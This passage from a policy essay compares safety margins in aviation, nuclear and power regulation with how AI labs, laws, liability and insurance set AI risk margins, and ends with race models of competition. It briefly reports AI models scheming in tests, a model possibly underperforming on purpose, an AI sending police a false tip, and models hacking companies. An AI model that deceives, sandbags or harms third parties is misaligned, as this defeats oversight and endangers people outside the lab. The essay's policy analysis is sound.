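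The FAA requires more than that multiplication. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, and failures that engineers can't show to be independent count as a single failure. Another rule covers pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and if it is present, the chance of the second failure must be only about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. In one of the FAA's examples, a pair has a combined probability of exactly one in a billion but breaks this rule because the hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present.

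These extra rules protect against errors in the calculation, and they would be sensible for AI safeguards too. For example, two classifiers that each miss 1 percent of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other.

#### Is the limit a place to stop?

British and American regulators have disagreed about what should happen once a plant meets its limit. HSE requires further reductions in risk as long as they are reasonably practicable. A similar NRC proposal in 1982 would have compared the cost of further safety improvements with their benefit, valued at $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. A change that spared the public 50 person-rem would have been worth up to $50,000.

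In 1983 the NRC limited cost-benefit analysis mainly to plants that missed a safety goal, and plants that met every goal needed no further analysis. The 1986 statement dropped the dollar figure used in the comparison. The NRC's advisory committee had worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions instead of one consideration among several.

Stopping at the limit is simpler and gives companies certainty, but it makes sense only if the estimate is accurate. When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a plant that appears to just meet its limit could easily be over it. A duty to keep making cheap improvements provides some protection against this.

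### The 2 percent in American reactors

A reactor's licence limits how much heat it may produce. From 1974, most US plants had to show that their emergency cooling would work if a major pipe broke while the reactor was running at 102 percent of that limit, to allow for errors in measuring the power. A plant licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat had to show this at 3,060 megawatts.

Operators calculate a reactor's power from the heat that its water carries away, so they need to know how fast the water flows. They usually work this out from the change in pressure as the water passes through a narrowed section of pipe. In the late 1990s the owner of Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, proposed a more accurate meter that times pulses of ultrasound travelling through the water. The NRC exempted the plant from the 102 percent requirement and raised its power limit. Other owners wanted the same, so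 in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) the NRC changed the requirement for everyone.

Under the new rule, a plant that can prove a smaller measurement error can use a smaller margin. If the cooling analysis already covers 102 percent of the old limit P and the new error is u, the highest limit the same analysis can support is

P_new = 1.02P / (1 + u).

With an error of 0.5 percent, the 3,000-megawatt plant could increase its power to 3,045 megawatts, a gain of 1.5 percent, without better emergency cooling. NRC (2000) expected increases of about 1 percent, but some plants got more. NRC later approved an increase from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts for each of two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. If the analysed power stayed the same, the margin shrank from 2 percent to about 0.35 percent. The extra 65 megawatts of heat per reactor would produce roughly 20 megawatts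 of electricity.

#### A margin with no recorded reason

Before reducing the margin, the NRC tried to find out why it was 2 percent. Under the 1974 rule, the margin allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that it might cover other uncertainties too. Staff went back through the hearings and testimony and found that an earlier draft mentioned only instrument error, but they found no explanation for the wording change or the choice of 2 percent.

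The NRC concluded that the margin had covered only measurement error. It had asked the public whether the margin should cover anything else, and nobody named another source of uncertainty. This supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because the comments came from four utilities, the industry's trade body and the manufacturer of the ultrasonic meter, all of whom supported the change.

The stronger argument was that the analysis contained much larger margins elsewhere. For example, analysts had to assume that the fuel would give off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. Experiments since 1974 suggested that such assumptions added hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit to the predicted peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. A 1 percent change in power changes that temperature by only about 15 degrees, so losing the 2 percent margin would probably have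 mattered little even if it had been covering something else.

The NRC's advisory committee still had a reasonable objection, recorded in NRC's *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*. The NRC was considering the change only for the cooling analysis, although plants would probably make the same change in their other accident analyses. According to NRC (1999), no other regulation contained the 102 percent figure, but many safety analyses used it. The objection is partly addressed in the final rule, under which plants that ask for more power are expected to show that those other analyses still hold.

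#### The conditions for shrinking it

The NRC attached conditions that would also suit other safety margins. The assumed power can never go below 100 percent of the licensed level, however accurate the meter is. Each plant that wants a higher power limit under the new rule has to apply for it and justify its own measurement error. If the better meter breaks, the plant has to use a less accurate measurement and may have to reduce power until the meter works again.

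The NRC had also asked the public what should happen if a plant found that its error was larger than 2 percent. The trade body suggested that the plant could use spare margin elsewhere in the analysis to cover the excess. The NRC refused. A plant could follow the standard method with all its cautious assumptions or do a realistic analysis that accounted for every uncertainty, but it couldn't combine the convenient parts of each. Without this rule, several people could use the same spare margin without noticing that others had already used it.

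The trade body argued that better meters would make plants safer, because a plant would be less likely to exceed the power its analysis had assumed. The NRC didn't accept this argument. A better meter makes a plant safer if the power limit stays the same, but a plant that uses the meter to run at higher power may have slightly less margin overall. The NRC acknowledged this possible loss and judged a small, controlled reduction acceptable.

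The 2 percent margin is still the default in the current regulation, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, which begins with an assumption of 1.02 times licensed power.

### Power lines and the weather

Power lines are a similar case, in which the margin changes by the hour. Current heats a line, and a line that gets too hot sags or is damaged, so operators limit the current. Many operators used to calculate that limit for a hot day and apply it for a whole season or year, which left a large unused margin on cold nights.

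In December 2021 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued Order 881, which requires operators to use forecast air temperatures when rating most lines for the next ten days. They must update the ratings at least hourly and allow for the absence of sunshine at night.

A simplified calculation shows how much air temperature can affect a power line's capacity. The heat from a current rises with its square, and the heat a line loses is roughly proportional to how much hotter it is than the air. Suppose a line may reach 100°C and its fixed rating assumes air at 40°C. When the air is at 10°C, the temperature difference is 90 degrees instead of 60, so the line can carry √(90/60), or 1.22, times its rated current. At 45°C, it can carry only 0.96 times that current. The fixed rating is therefore too cautious on most days, but it would let the line overheat on the hottest ones.

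The reactor rule rewards better measurement of a quantity the operator is trying to hold steady. Order 881 makes the limit vary with conditions nobody controls, as Morozov and colleagues' controller let the pendulum move faster where the tolerance was looser. The order recovers only part of the unused capacity, because operators still need a margin for forecast errors and don't have to measure wind, which cools lines a great deal.

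AI safeguards can work similarly. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, for example, check a suspicious conversation more closely before blocking it. Unlike a thermometer, though, a classifier has to work even when someone is trying to fool it.

### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for both a rule on acceptable risk and a safety margin. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

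For each risk, the developer has to define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the current model hasn't reached. It then has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It may go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and account for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. For example, the model might become more capable after the assessment, the testers might have failed to bring out everything it can do, or someone might bypass a safeguard. The Code sets no figure for the acceptable risk or the margin.

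In control terms, the tier is a constraint, and the developer has to tighten it by acting at a lower score. Suppose a lab decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can answer 50 percent of the questions on a test of weapons knowledge. If the test has 100 questions, chance alone gives scores near that level a standard deviation of about 5 points. To keep the probability of missing a dangerous model by chance at 5 percent, the lab multiplies the standard deviation by 1.645, which gives a margin of about 8 points, and treats a model as dangerous once it scores about 42 percent.

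The lab also thinks better prompting could add 10 points and improvements before the next test could add 5. This brings the total margin to 23 points, so stricter safeguards should start at a score of 27 percent. Adding all three figures assumes that all three effects occur at once, which may be too cautious, but only the first figure, 8 points, was calculated.

The lab could improve the other figures by checking its own record, and the Code mentions the accuracy of past assessments as a consideration. If outside testers never got more than 4 extra points from the lab's last several models, the lab could argue for a total margin of 17 points instead of 23. The argument would fail if the next model worked differently from the earlier ones or deliberately did badly on the test.

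### Why labs struggle to give numbers

The harder question in this example is why the limit is 50 percent. To apply any of the three rules, a lab has to estimate the probability of harm from a test score, which doesn't measure that probability directly.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example of the results labs have. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an implicit argument for risk reduction and suggest that the developer may accept what is left as residual risk.

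But the 1 percent is a share of test situations. If similar situations come up 1,000 times a year in real use, the model would scheme about ten times. The yearly risk of catastrophe would then be 0.1 percent if 1 in 10,000 attempts leads to one, and nearly 10 percent if 1 in 100 does. Nobody has measured how often an attempt would lead to catastrophe, and there is no accident record to check an estimate against because the harm has never happened.

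Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with AI systems for this sort of reason, but they still recommend much of the process around those methods. A developer would list hazards, remove the ones it can, reduce the rest and document the remaining risk. A named risk owner would then use ALARP to decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. They want this process to start before training, and they criticise AI researchers who build a safety argument only when a model is ready for release. Their sample argument leaves its evidence as "X%" in several places, which is normal for a template but leaves open whether a lab could fill in the figures convincingly and how small X would have to be.

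Older industries' risk figures also leave out deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of outside events excludes sabotage. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Many of the worst harms that AI labs worry about involve deliberate misuse of a model, and the older figures exclude the closest equivalents to it.

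Regulators have other ways of setting a standard when they can't estimate a probability. The FAA found that it couldn't define realistic scenarios for cabin evacuations, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation equipment. HSE expects companies to start with recognised good practice whatever risk they estimate, and has found that this controls the risk in most cases.

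This seems the most workable approach for AI for now. A regulator or lab can require a tested set of safeguards, then ask whether each further measure is worth its cost under a range of assumptions. The $200 million safeguard is worth buying at a factor of 3 if it lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm by 0.13 percentage points, and people can debate whether it does without agreeing on the exact risk. But good practice took decades to develop in aviation and chemical engineering, often after accidents, and Feakins and colleagues note that AI has no comparable body of industry standards yet.

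### How much AI risk people would accept

A fixed limit for AI would also require some idea of how much risk the people exposed to it will tolerate, but surveys more often cover how likely a disaster is. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate for extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human control, within the next hundred years was 5 percent.

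A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for a risk of death imposed on the public. HSE also applies stricter standards when one event could kill many people. The risk estimated by the typical researcher in that survey would therefore be unacceptable by the standards of British industry. The estimates are rough and changed with the wording, but they would have to be five times too high for the risk to fall to HSE's limit.

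A person's estimate of a risk doesn't show whether they find it acceptable. Some researchers may think that AI's benefits justify a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, while others may want development to stop at a much lower figure. A useful survey would describe the risk, the benefits and who receives them, then ask for the highest yearly chance of catastrophe that people would accept. Even then, few people have much sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. HSE avoided this problem at Canvey Island by starting from a decision about particular factories. Parliament had discussed that decision, and ministers had to answer for it.

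## Assigning the decision and the cost

Executives at the labs set most of the safety margins for AI models, and most of the people who would suffer in an accident have no say. No elected official has to answer for a model's safety margin the way ministers did for the risk at Canvey Island.

### Who decides inside the labs

At Anthropic, two people make the routine decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is the company's safety framework, staff write a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. (The Trust is a group of trustees who elect most of the board.)

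The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people this approval is meant to check, also interprets the policy and so may decide whether this approval is required.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no formal veto over the text. Since an update in April, the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. However, they may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and they have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive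 after the decision.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, under a structure that Fortune had described the month before. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended.

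This protects the safety margin from ordinary investors, who have almost no control and so can't force a release. It protects the margin less from the founders, who include the chief executive. If the trustees objected to a routine release, their main recourse would be to elect different directors and hope that the new board overruled management, which could easily take longer than the release.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a Safety and Security Committee of directors oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that this committee could halt a release. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers decisions to "appropriate" corporate bodies and gives three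 internal councils as examples, so an outsider can't tell which council, if any, could stop a product launch.

### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require the largest developers to address severe risks, but none sets a maximum probability of harm.

| Law | Main duties | Who chooses the acceptable risk | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The developer, subject to challenge by the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
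| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU goes furthest, because it requires developers to reduce risk as well as describe it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties for general-purpose models, and it can restrict or recall a model. If it did so over a developer's objections, it would in effect decide how much risk is acceptable.

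California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer must write about these risks, but can comply while judging a high probability of such an incident acceptable. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's.

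Both state laws have the side effect of giving labs a reason to keep their published safety margins vague, because a lab can be fined for missing a precise margin and a vague one is hard to violate. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the law may not bind the company to everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The fines are also small compared with the cost of a major safeguard. At $1 million each, 200 fines would equal the cost of the $200 million safeguard in the earlier example.

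The federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. A draft executive order would have given it 90 days to review the most capable models, but after industry objections, President Trump signed a version in June 2026 that allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

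Three weeks later the administration took a firmer line on incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and interacted improperly with government websites, the White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). This duty applies after something goes wrong, so the labs still decide how large a safety margin to keep.

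### Who pays and who is at risk

The people who pay for a safeguard and the people it protects overlap only partly.

| Group | What a stricter margin costs them | What a looser margin exposes them to | Their say in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | False refusals, slower or dearer service | Bad advice, misuse of their data | They can switch to another product |
| Researchers | Blocked questions, restricted access, waiting for secure computing | The same accidents as everyone else | Some, if they work at the lab |
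| Shareholders | Lost revenue, later releases | Losing the value of their shares | Almost none at Anthropic, apart from the founders |
| Third parties | Benefits that arrive later | Death, injury, theft, damage to systems they depend on | Only through governments and courts |

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but a third party's losses have no such limit. The police in Philadelphia and the companies that OpenAI's models hacked in July were third parties, with no contract under which they could have demanded a larger safety margin.

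The $200 million safeguard prevents $250 million of expected harm a year, so it leaves society $50 million better off. If the lab would pay for only 10 percent of the harm after an accident, the safeguard saves it $25 million, so a lab that considers only its own money will decline it. The lab would have to expect to pay for at least 80 percent of the harm before the purchase made sense.

The same split can also make a margin too large. Suppose the safeguard's false refusals cost users who have no alternative $60 million a year. The total cost is then $260 million, which is more than the harm prevented. A lab that feared a scandal more than it feared annoying those users might still adopt the safeguard. A regulator would have the same bias if the public blamed it for accidents but seldom for refusals, so moving the decision outside the lab doesn't automatically correct the problem.

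Some companies have offered to share their profits with the public. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. VandeHei and Allen value that stake at $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI. These gifts could be worth more than the $50 billion cost of the accident in the example, but its victims would have no claim on the money. The shares would also probably lose value after an accident, when people needed compensation.

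### What liability changes

Liability law makes a lab pay for harm it causes to others, which gives it a reason to buy safeguards that protect them. The strength of that reason depends on the legal rule and on how much the lab can pay.

Under strict liability, the lab pays for the accident however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court using that test would find a lab negligent for leaving it out.

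A lab can't pay more than its assets are worth. The table below assumes that victims always win when the law is on their side, and that a lab with the safeguard counts as careful.

| Most the lab can pay | Yearly saving from the safeguard, strict liability | Yearly saving from the safeguard, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
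| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million |

Under strict liability, the safeguard is worth buying only for a lab that could pay more than $40 billion in damages. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $20 billion, because a lab that buys the safeguard is not liable. Victims then bear the remaining 0.5 percent risk, an expected loss of $250 million a year. Strict liability puts that loss on the lab, up to the amount it can pay.

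Negligence also requires courts to decide which precautions were worth taking. As with the ALARP rule, that judgment depends on a probability nobody knows well, and the lab usually has better information than the court. Victims must also prove that the model caused the harm, which may be hard if the attacker combined its advice with information from other sources. If they could prove it only half the time, every saving in the table would halve. A lab with $50 billion would then save $125 million under strict liability, so it would refuse the safeguard.

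Economists call a firm that can't pay for the damage it does judgment-proof. Even the largest labs could be judgment-proof, because an accident on the scale of a pandemic could cost several trillion dollars. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, but much of that value is an expectation of future profit, which a catastrophe could destroy. No court can collect damages after human extinction, so liability gives a lab no extra reason to prevent it.

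### What insurance adds

If the law required the lab to insure against the full $50 billion, a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident would mean a premium of $500 million just to cover the expected loss. The safeguard would halve that premium, so the lab would save $250 million by spending $200 million. The insurer would also have its own reason to check that the safeguard worked.

This requires the insurer to know the risk and to charge less for a safer model. If it charges every lab the same, insurance removes the lab's reason to be careful. A low limit on cover also leaves the lab with too little reason to add the safeguard. If the policy pays out at most $5 billion, the safeguard cuts the premium by only $25 million, the same amount it saves the lab that would pay 10 percent of the harm.

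Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none from an AI catastrophe. They also need losses to be spread out, but one flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators now carry about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress, so the public still bears the risk of the largest accidents. A similar pool for AI companies would have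 few members, and one large claim could bankrupt several of them.

Liability and insurance are useful for accidents a lab could survive and pay for. For larger accidents, someone outside the lab has to be able to require precautions in advance.

### Amodei's plan

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

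Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, describes how the plan would work. Labs would assess a model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check it for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would have much the same access as employees, as bank examiners do. To control the pace of development, Amodei would rather hold back models whose abilities exceed their safeguards than limit labs' computing power, because the first approach rewards labs for making their models safer.

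Together, these powers would move the final decision from the lab to a public agency. The agency would still have to decide how strong a safeguard each ability requires, and it would struggle, as the labs do now, to turn test scores into probabilities.

Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, so that staff could look for faults before the model had a chance to pass them on. How much the wait slows the lab's progress depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If a lab finishes a new model every 120 days, the wait is equal to half to three-quarters of that interval.

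| Wait | Research lost if the new model adds 10% to its speed | Research lost if the new model doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1% | 6% |
| 60 days | 5% | 25% |
| 90 days | 7% | 38% |

The wait reduces capability only a little while AI helps modestly with its own development, but much more once AI is rapidly speeding that development up, which is when Amodei thinks the wait matters most. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A law would impose the longer wait on every lab it covered.

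OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise only as labs proved their safeguards. The essay doesn't name anyone to enforce the limits, as Parekh points out, so each lab could end up judging its own proof.

Before either essay appeared, Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work. Amodei's plan addresses part of this objection by specifying powers and a waiting period. It leaves hard cases unresolved, such as when a model counts as "much stronger" and whether a lab could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

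### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that the plan creates "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and startups can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He adds that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

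Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If assessments and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on them, and a startup with $40 million spends half. A company can also sincerely fear an accident and still benefit from rules that keep out its rivals, so the sincerity of Amodei's warnings doesn't rule out such a benefit.

Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. A business that adapts an approved model for its invoices would then have little or nothing to file.

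Another problem with an exemption based on revenue is that a small company can release a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about downloadable models whose users can remove the safeguards. A threshold based on capability would cover these models, but a startup that crossed it would face the full fixed cost. The government could pay for the startup's tests, which would shift the cost from developers to taxpayers. That seems defensible, since taxpayers are also among the people at risk.

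Sacks had made a different challenge in September, after the heads of the largest labs endorsed a slower pace. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Sacks wrote that if they meant it, they should slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait partly meet that challenge. They show that the company will make some sacrifice, but the wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it proposes for everybody.

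Critics also disagree about the alternative. Sacks's objection points towards fewer rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but asks why the company winning the race should design its rules, which points towards having somebody else write them.

The choice between state and federal law also affects who decides. A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules specified how federal law would override state law far more fully than it specified thresholds, measurements or assessors. If Congress passed the override and left the rest for later, it would remove the states' rules and return most decisions to the labs. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and doesn't want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. Both positions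 weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a lab seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite.

### A standards body run by the industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a body that would set standards for the industry. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs had first wanted federal oversight.

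Such a body could write technical rules faster than Congress and hire people who understand the models. But the companies that pay for a safeguard would decide whether to require it. Members who each expected to pay for 10 percent of the harm could agree unanimously not to require the $200 million safeguard.

FINRA avoids some of this because nearly all brokers who deal with the public have to join, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. A voluntary AI body would have the industry funding without those powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* likewise argues that such a regulator's effectiveness will depend on its design. At a minimum, the people at risk need seats that the labs can't fill, and a government agency needs the power to reject a weak standard.

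Anthropic has proposed that developers hire independent evaluators with no financial ties to them. Developers could still pick the most lenient evaluator, so the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning them, The Decoder reports.

### Bans and stronger public control

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make the decision itself. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban is the largest possible safety margin for the systems it covers. It protects third parties without relying on a lab's competence or anyone's estimate of the risk, which is an advantage when the estimates are so poor. But people would lose the benefits of those systems, including any medical treatments the systems would have helped discover.

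Amodei calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that companies can build it safely. Amodei has a stake in the second claim because his company depends on it. Leicht also opposes a pause, arguing that development might later resume in worse conditions. People drafting a ban would face the specification problem too, because a list of precursor traits could be so broad that it covers useful products already on sale, or so narrow that it misses the dangerous system.

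Other governments are considering powers short of a ban. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Hashim and colleagues report that California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. An emergency shutdown power would let the state decide when to switch off a running model, a decision that no American law now clearly assigns to anyone outside the company.

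## Predicting how competition affects the margin

When labs choose their own safety margins, each lab's choice depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two labs share a market worth 100. If both keep a margin, each earns 50. If one drops it, that lab moves faster and takes 60, leaving 40 for the other. If both drop it, neither gets ahead and each earns 50. Dropping the margin also gives a lab a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs it 30, an average loss of 3.

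| | Rival keeps its margin | Rival drops its margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its margin | 50 | 40 |
| Lab drops its margin | 57 | 47 |

Dropping the margin earns a lab 7 more whatever the rival does. Both labs therefore drop it and earn 47 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to keep the margin doesn't help, because each lab still gains 7 by breaking its promise.

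The result depends on the numbers. Dropping the margin gains a lab 10 in sales but costs it a tenth of the price of an accident, so doing so is unprofitable if an accident would cost the lab more than 100. That is twice what a careful lab earns in this example, and liability can impose such a cost only on a lab that can pay it.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

Real labs can also reduce a margin without removing it entirely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's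 success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also makes its AI riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance, at

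s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams raises the risk because a cut improves a team's chances as much as before, while the team is less likely to build the AI that the cut makes dangerous. Hostility raises the risk by making a rival's win more worth preventing.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Hostility e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
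|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information does harm because a team that learns a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so safety is close to zero when the two are nearly even.

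There are exceptions. In the table, full information is safer at e = 0.5 than knowing only one's own capability. More teams can also lower the risk if skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

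The alarming figures come partly from setting μ to 1, which lets the least capable team possible catch the most capable one by dropping all precautions. With μ = 5, five maximally hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities would choose full safety. Nobody has measured μ or e for AI labs, so the model is better for predicting whether a change raises or lowers the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

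A newer model supports the prediction about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and find that firms put a larger share into speed when there are more of them. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The effect of extra resources also depends on this critical number. Below it, they can make development safer, because firms spend some of them on safety.

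### Spending cheaper safety on performance

If labs can only keep or drop the margin, reducing the performance they lose by keeping it can lead them to keep it. If dropping the margin won only 2 points of the market instead of 10, the gain would be less than the average accident loss of 3, and neither lab would drop it. But a lab that can choose any level of performance could keep the same risk and build something more powerful.

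Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model around this choice. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance, and a safety breakthrough raises that maximum. Labs may then use the breakthrough to increase performance, much as drivers may go faster because they have seat belts. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive web page, calls this risk compensation. Competition strengthens the effect, since every rival has the same breakthrough and can use it to get ahead. In some cases, the labs' systems end up as risky as before.

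An Effective Altruism Forum post, *notes on risk compensation*, shows that even a single lab can behave this way. The lab picks a capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. The lab's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is, so k is the value it places on a world without the AI. Its best choice is C = S − k. The table uses k = 1 and a technical limit of 3 on C.

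| Safety work S | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
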